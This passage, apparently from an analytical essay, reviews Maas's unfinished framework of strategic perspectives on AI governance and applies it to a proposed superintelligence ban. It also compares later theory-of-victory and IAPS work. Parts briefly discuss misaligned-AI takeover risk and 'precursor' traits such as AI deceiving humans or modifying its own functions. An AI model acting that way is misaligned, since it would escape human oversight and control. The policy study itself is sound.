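Uribe and Scholz endorsed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in early September 2026. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban would also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new federal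 agency had set rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The verdicts below are an illustration of how to use the list, and Maas is not responsible for them.

**Containing.** Someone with this view would probably support the bill, on the assumption that other countries can be brought to show similar restraint. If they can't, the ban might only change where superintelligence gets built. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements to prevent this. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common belief that such coordination is incredibly hard, noting that four of the people apparently caught up in the race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

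A supporter of Containing who wants only a delay might still oppose the bill. The AI commentator Gary Marcus takes roughly this position in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He says that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps even for years, and that an AI agency certainly is, but he opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

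The superintelligence ban proposed by Casar and Sanders is written expressly for future AI, so it is the right kind of law from an Anticipatory point of view. Whether it is a good one depends on whether its drafters can describe the dangerous systems in advance. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. A critic in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. If so, an Anticipatory supporter who wants to stop only future systems should ask for a narrower definition, though one who thinks today's systems are already too dangerous might be happy with the current one.

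The agency is attractive from the **adaptation-enabling** perspective because it would monitor advanced systems, take advice from an expert board and make rules as it learned more. The permanent ban is much less attractive. A supporter of this view would also want the agency to be able to revise the definition of superintelligence without waiting for Congress. These preferences depend on the assumption that officials will understand AI better later and still have time to act.

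If you take the **Partisan** perspective and your champion is an American company, the bill stops it from finishing the race. The case against the bill then depends on assuming that a rival would carry on and that your champion would use the technology better than the rival would. President Trump takes a similar view of AI, with America as the champion. According to Roll Call, he told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that America was well ahead of China.

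From the Prosaic Engineering perspective, a pause could help if alignment researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models, but it would also slow their work if they need each new generation of models to discover the next set of problems. The permanent ban is harder to support because it would rule out the superhuman systems that their methods might eventually make safe.

The exercise is most useful for finding facts that matter to several camps. Both the supporter of Containing and the Partisan need to know what China would do if America stopped. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Better evidence about how China would respond could change minds on both sides. Another argument about whether superintelligence is dangerous might not, since a Partisan may already think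 it is extremely dangerous and want a careful developer to build it first for that reason.

The exercise also involves judging the bill as though it could pass. Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to do so in a Republican-controlled Congress. Whatever advocates thought of its contents, they might therefore support it to draw attention to the issue, or oppose it for fear that a failed ban would discredit milder laws.

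### What other writers took from the list

The GreaterWrong copy of the introduction lists 17 posts and comments that linked to it between July 2022 and May 2023. Counting all of them would overstate its influence, since they include newsletters, duplicate posts, one of Maas's essays and reports from an organisation that had supported him. A few writers did use or discuss his work.

In August 2022 one writer divided the task of avoiding an AGI catastrophe into technical alignment, careful decisions about deployment, and coordination between developers. The writer recommended Maas's optimism table as a list of strategies that make sense under different views of how tractable the technical and governance problems are. A commenter on the introduction had warned against a similar reading. The writer also added a point missing from the table, that success on one task could partly make up for failure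 on another. A person's strategy would therefore depend on how much extra effort would achieve on each task, as well as on how hard the tasks were.

A May 2023 post on keeping malevolent people from controlling AGI used the list more narrowly. It listed helping a trusted developer win the race as a possible response, with a question mark, and cited Maas's Partisan perspective for the idea.

*Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)* describes a tool for mapping policy proposals, arguments and open questions as a network, and names Maas's work as a plausible use for it. The tool could have let researchers look up the objections to a claim without reading a whole literature. But the post, published on the same day as Maas's introduction, summarized a project its author had already frozen after failing to get a grant.

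*Cruxes for nuclear risk reduction efforts* (2022) describes an attempt to draw a network of the possible goals of work on nuclear risk, which its author thought might be similar to Maas's project. The author eventually turned to a list of questions instead. The first is how worthwhile reducing nuclear risk is compared with other goals. Readers then decide which outcome they want, such as preventing any nuclear war or only the worst kinds, and look for the best strategy and specific actions to carry it out. They may also return to an earlier question, because a goal is less attractive if none of the ways to reach it looks promising.

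A list of questions largely avoids the complaint about picking one perspective, because people can answer for themselves instead of looking for a cluster that fits. But it can't show which answers tend to go together or which groups are likely to hinder each other. The questions may be more useful to a researcher planning her own work, while someone trying to coordinate a whole field still needs something like Maas's map of perspectives.

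## What became of the project, and who has done the missing parts?

Maas planned six parts and four appendices but published only two of the parts. In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* he expected to produce the rest "over the coming months". Most of the work was in the fifth part, which was to cover six things for each perspective: its assumptions, its theory of victory, its internal tensions, historical analogies and counter-examples, recommended actions, and its strengths and drawbacks as an outsider would see them. Covering all fourteen named perspectives would take 84 short analyses, a lot for one person to write alongside other research.

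Maas at first intended to continue the sequence. He told one reader that he aimed to restart posting later that month. When another asked whether he would continue after the second post, he answered "I will!", but said it would probably be as a long report. He offered to send a very rough draft to anyone who messaged him. No such report seems to have come out. The forum posts listed under his name run to November 2023 and include no third part, though he still promises all fifteen perspectives in his description of the sequence.

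Some of the material appeared in other forms. Maas, by then a research affiliate at CSER, linked to several drafts in forum comments, including a literature review on governing transformative AI, a collection of terms, and a list of technical and governance variables for building scenarios. These correspond to three of the four planned appendices. Two long reports from 2023 cover the same topics.

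| Planned | What Maas published |
| --- | --- |
| Part 1: introduction | The first post |
| Part 2: background, and what clarity requires | The second post |
| Part 3: goals and scope | Nothing separate |
| Part 4: components of a perspective | A definition, in the second post and again in 2023 |
| Part 5: the fifteen perspectives | Slogans, and an essay that bears on Containing |
| Part 6: how common each perspective is, and four ways to navigate between them | Only his own tentative rule, in a comment |
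| Appendix 1: definitions | *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* |
| Appendix 2: existing work | His 2023 literature review |
| Appendix 3: scope, limits and risks | Nothing separate |
| Appendix 4: strategic parameters | The first third of the literature review |

The introduction also linked to its short version, an online database in Airtable, so readers in 2022 may have had more information than the slogans alone.

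### What survived in the 2023 reports

Maas's literature review has three parts, on the problem, the options and the proposals, which resemble his first three orders of work. It is mainly an organised list of sources. For example, it lists ten routes by which developers might reach advanced AI, from scaling up existing methods to simulating a human brain, and cites arguments for and against scaling. Maas estimated that he had captured at most about 70% of the relevant work, since much of it was unpublished, and he invited others to write fuller reviews of single topics.

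The review identifies who thinks that scaling will be enough, but it is much less help with what an Anticipatory researcher should do differently if those people are right, which is the kind of question the fourth order was meant to answer. The aims also changed slightly. Maas had hoped that the sequence would contribute to clarity, consensus and coherence, but the review aims for "strategic clarity or coherence" and leaves consensus to a footnote that defines all three terms and cites the sequence.

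*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, along with terms for the field and its theories of change. It keeps the four-part definition of a strategic perspective but renames it a "strategic approach". The new name may be better, since Maas had agreed with a reader that "perspective" wrongly suggests you must pick one. Neither report's outline has a section for the fifteen-part list.

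Maas gives a good reason for collecting definitions. He cites work by Murdick and others showing that the definition of "AI research" affects which country appears to be ahead. A Partisan who wants to help the leader and a Coalitionist who wants to bring the rivals together could therefore agree on the facts but disagree about who is leading, because they define the term differently.

Containing is the only perspective that got anything like a chapter, in Maas's August 2022 essay on technological restraint. The essay covers the analogies, the counter-examples and some of the drawbacks. It would have been more useful if it had also explained how containment would end, and whether it means a delay or a permanent stop.

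### How many people hold each view?

Nobody seems to have counted how many people hold each of Maas's perspectives. The nearest substitute is the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, by Michael Aird and Max Räuker of Rethink Priorities. They approached nearly four times as many people as Clarke had guessed worked in the whole field, so they must have defined the field much more broadly; 47% replied. They approached people they already had reason to consider knowledgeable, so their sample can't show how common a view is among everyone working on AI governance.

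Aird and Räuker attached conditions to sharing the results. People may answer more frankly under such conditions, but they are awkward for a field whose members didn't know each other's assumptions.

A survey about goals also can't show who holds which perspective. A Partisan and a supporter of Containing might both give export controls on chips the highest score, one to protect a champion's lead and the other to slow everyone down. To tell them apart, you would have to ask what they expected the controls to achieve.

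### What would winning look like?

Maas made a theory of victory part of every perspective but never published a full one. In 2024 Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock of Convergence Analysis, a research group, published a post on what such a theory needs. They don't mention Maas by name, but they share his concern with clarity and coherence. (Justin Bullock is not the Charlie Bullock who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*.)

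Katzke and Bullock define a theory of victory as an "endgame" and a strategy for reaching it. In the endgame, AI poses only a "negligible" existential risk, either permanently or at least until people have had time to plan the future carefully. The endgame must also keep humanity's options open, which rules out a perfectly secure dictatorship. The strategy must be plausible and actionable. Hoping that AI development hits an unforeseen technical barrier doesn't qualify, because nobody can act on it.

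Their standard for "negligible" risk, an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, is looser than it sounds. If the risk is the same every year, an expected 500 years means a 0.2% risk each year and a 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%, chance of failure within a century. At 5,000 years, that chance is about 2%. Most people who worry about AI wouldn't call 18% negligible, so the upper end of the range fits the term much better.

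Katzke and Bullock discuss three candidates. The simplest is a moratorium, in which international coordination prevents development beyond some threshold. Humanity could lift it later, so it preserves options, but it would take unprecedented cooperation and tight control of computing power. They find the precedents mixed. Countries have mostly kept nuclear weapons from spreading since the Cold War, but have made less progress on disarmament. Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped even the partial successes by turning world opinion against using the bomb, and AI may lack similar help.

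The second candidate, which they call an "AI Leviathan", would leave enforcement of the limits to one AI system under reliable control, or to one agency equipped with AI. Whoever builds TAI first could impose it, or several developers could set it up together. It would solve the enforcement problem, but a mistake in its design might be permanent. Katzke and Bullock also admit that the plan leaves many questions open, including who should build the Leviathan and how to make it represent everyone's interests.

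Their test for choosing between a Leviathan and a moratorium without one seems wrong. They write that a Leviathan isn't worth it if the first transformative AI is more likely to pursue problematic goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. Suppose those chances are 30% and 20%. By their test, the Leviathan isn't worth it, even though the AI has a 70% chance of behaving well and the moratorium has only a 20% chance of holding. If the two failures would be equally bad, the 30% should be compared with the moratorium's 80% chance of failing.

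The last candidate is defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain. It means using advanced AI to develop defences, for instance against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, quickly enough to stay ahead of attacks. Companies can't be expected to do this for profit alone, so governments would have to fund defensive technologies and ban some offensive ones, but it isn't always clear in advance which technologies are defensive and which are offensive. Katzke and Bullock think this approach might work better alongside something like a moratorium than by itself.

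The moratorium belongs with Containing. A Leviathan could be Partisan or Coalitional, depending on who builds it, and if the first developer used it to shut down every rival, that would also be a pivotal act. Defensive acceleration doesn't fit any of the fourteen named perspectives well. It overlaps with Prosaic Engineering and Environment-shaping, but neither slogan covers changing the order in which technologies arrive. It may be the best candidate so far for Maas's "Perspective X".

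Katzke and Bullock also did some of the historical work that Maas had planned. They recount that after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell suggested the United States could use its temporary nuclear monopoly to force other countries to disarm, if necessary through one or two brief wars. Einstein, who wanted a world government instead, replied to this sort of proposal that even an easy victory would mean a ground invasion of Europe and Asia and leave Western Europe in ruins. The argument looks a lot like the one between Partisans and Coalitionists.

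But the analogy fails in ways that matter to both camps. Unlike the builders of a bomb, the builders of TAI might have to fear losing control of it, which gives even a selfish developer a reason to hold back. On the other hand, TAI would be useful for medicine and ordinary business, so there would be strong reasons to build it even without a rival. A thief can also copy an AI model, so a monopoly on TAI could end much sooner than the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years.

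A reader of the post proposed another endgame, in which a few powerful actors avoid conflict by getting along or deterring one another. Someone else objected that this balance would not survive further advances in AI and might collapse within a few years. That is a serious objection to calling it an endgame, but a few years of peace could still be valuable if people used them to arrange something better.

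### How conditions change the choice

The lists in this later work are short partly because the number of comparisons grows quickly. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an earlier post in the Convergence Analysis series, recommends judging strategies across several plausible futures and notes that more futures require more complicated methods. Six strategic parameters with three possible values each would give 729 scenarios, and rating Maas's fourteen named perspectives in each would take 10,206 judgements. Rating three strategies with only two such parameters would take 27.

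A later analysis co-written by Katzke is about that small. It compares three strategies according to how soon TAI arrives and how difficult alignment is:

- **Cooperative Development** uses national and international regulation to give trustworthy developers an advantage, so that their systems can protect everyone else against dangerous ones.
- **Strategic Advantage** has the United States or a group of allies take control of AI labs, openly or in effect, and race to a dominant position.
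- **Global Moratorium** stops frontier development above a certain level until alignment and governance have caught up.

Cooperative Development does best when alignment is easy or TAI is decades away. Strategic Advantage does better when alignment is fairly easy but TAI is less than about five years away, because there is little time to negotiate and a race is likely anyway. If alignment is very hard, it hardly matters who wins the race, and a moratorium comes out best in the analysis unless there is plenty of time.

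This agrees with Maas's rule when alignment is very hard, but not when timelines are extremely short and the odds of success are decent. In the second case, Maas would switch to Anticipatory work and Pivotal Engineering. Katzke and his co-authors think a moratorium may be necessary if TAI arrives as soon as 2027, even if alignment is easy or moderately difficult, because they also count dangers that remain when AI does what its owner wants, such as misuse and war between states. Maas's rule is based only on timelines and the chances of alignment, which seems too narrow if those other dangers are large.

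The analysis also covers how easily governments could switch from one strategy to another. Governments that start with Cooperative Development can tighten the rules into a moratorium or turn to a national race. Going from a race back to cooperation is much harder, because the race will have destroyed trust. Governments could move from a moratorium to cooperation, but if chips kept improving in the meantime, lifting the moratorium might cause a sudden burst of progress. This is a reason to start with Cooperative Development even if you doubt that you will end there. Maas similarly preferred a default portfolio that kept options open.

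These ratings are better as a guide to how to change your mind as you learn more about timelines or alignment than as a ready-made recommendation. They assume that you start out roughly indifferent between the three strategies and that all three are possible, although Katzke and his co-authors consider the moratorium the hardest to get governments to adopt.

### Nine visions from IAPS

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, which Delaney and colleagues wrote for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), comes nearest to the comparison Maas had in mind. It probably appeared in early 2026, since the list of publications headed by IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* has it next to the institute's takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit, held that February.

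They want people working on policy to see how their projects fit into different high-level approaches, and to find objectives worth pursuing under several of them. Their method starts with cruxes, then moves to visions and finally to objectives. A crux is an uncertainty that affects how achievable or desirable a vision is, such as how fast AI progresses or how much it will disrupt relations between countries. Someone who expects AI to give a large military advantage might be drawn to a vision with tight government control, and then prioritise secure data centres over support for small AI firms.

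Delaney and colleagues rate each of their nine visions on feasibility and on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. They show the ratings in red, yellow and green. According to BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, they also place the visions on two axes, from private to government control and from centralised to distributed development.

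The separate ratings are a clear improvement on Maas's optimism table, which had only overall scores for technology and governance. A plan to put the best developers under one government could reduce the danger of a misaligned AI takeover while increasing the danger that the government itself seizes power. Maas's table had no column for this conflict. The worry about who ends up with power is also mostly implicit in his fifteen slogans, except perhaps in the hope that the Partisan's champion has good values.

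The axes leave out much of what Maas included, though. A Path-setter and an Anticipatory drafter might want the same mixture of public and private control and still disagree about whether to write laws for today's AI or future AI. Network-building has no obvious position on the axes, because it prepares people to influence whoever ends up in charge. The Skeptical and Prioritarian views have no obvious position either, because their supporters would rather work on something else. Maas mapped what people in the field might do and why, including doing nothing, so several of his slogans would give a government little guidance. IAPS maps how a country or the world might handle powerful AI, which doesn't directly settle what a person should work on next.

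The four ratings are subjective, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge, and it isn't obvious how to combine them. Feasibility and safety ratings alone can't show which vision is better, because that also depends on the chance of a good outcome if the attempt fails. In an invented example, vision A has a 20% chance of being achieved and would then give a 95% chance of a good outcome, while vision B has an 80% chance of being achieved and would then give 70%. If a failed attempt at A still leaves a 60% chance of a good outcome, because it builds trust between rivals, and a failed attempt at B leaves 30%, the total for A is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 67%, against 62% for B. If a failed attempt at A left only a 50% chance, its total would fall to 59% and B would be ahead.

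Looking for objectives that suit many visions avoids some of this trouble. Delaney and colleagues' leading example, better cybersecurity at AI developers, also does well on Maas's map. It protects a Partisan's champion, and it helps Containing because a thief with a stolen model could ignore any pause. Katzke and Bullock recommend the same kind of search, but one of their examples, raising public awareness of AI risk, does worse. Maas had noted that some Path-setters, Network-builders and Pivotal Engineers would rather not talk to policymakers about AGI, and a public campaign would make that silence hard to keep. An objective can therefore look robust because a map leaves out the people who would object to it.

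Counting the visions in which an objective helps can also mislead, because the nine aren't equally likely to come about. An objective that helps slightly in eight of them may be worth less than one that is essential in the ninth, if the world is heading toward the ninth.

### What students read now

BlueDot has built a unit of its governance course around this kind of comparison. An earlier version, BlueDot's *Unit 3*, was headed "The Proposal Landscape" and already included the IAPS report. In the current version, "Visions of Victory", students first read *Radical Optionality* by Winter and Bullock, then use the IAPS report to place that strategy among the nine visions. The other required reading, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, examines the assumptions behind five American governance proposals, including those about who would oversee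 AI and whether the mechanism would work.

Katzke and Bullock's post on theories of victory is optional. Maas's sequence isn't on the list.
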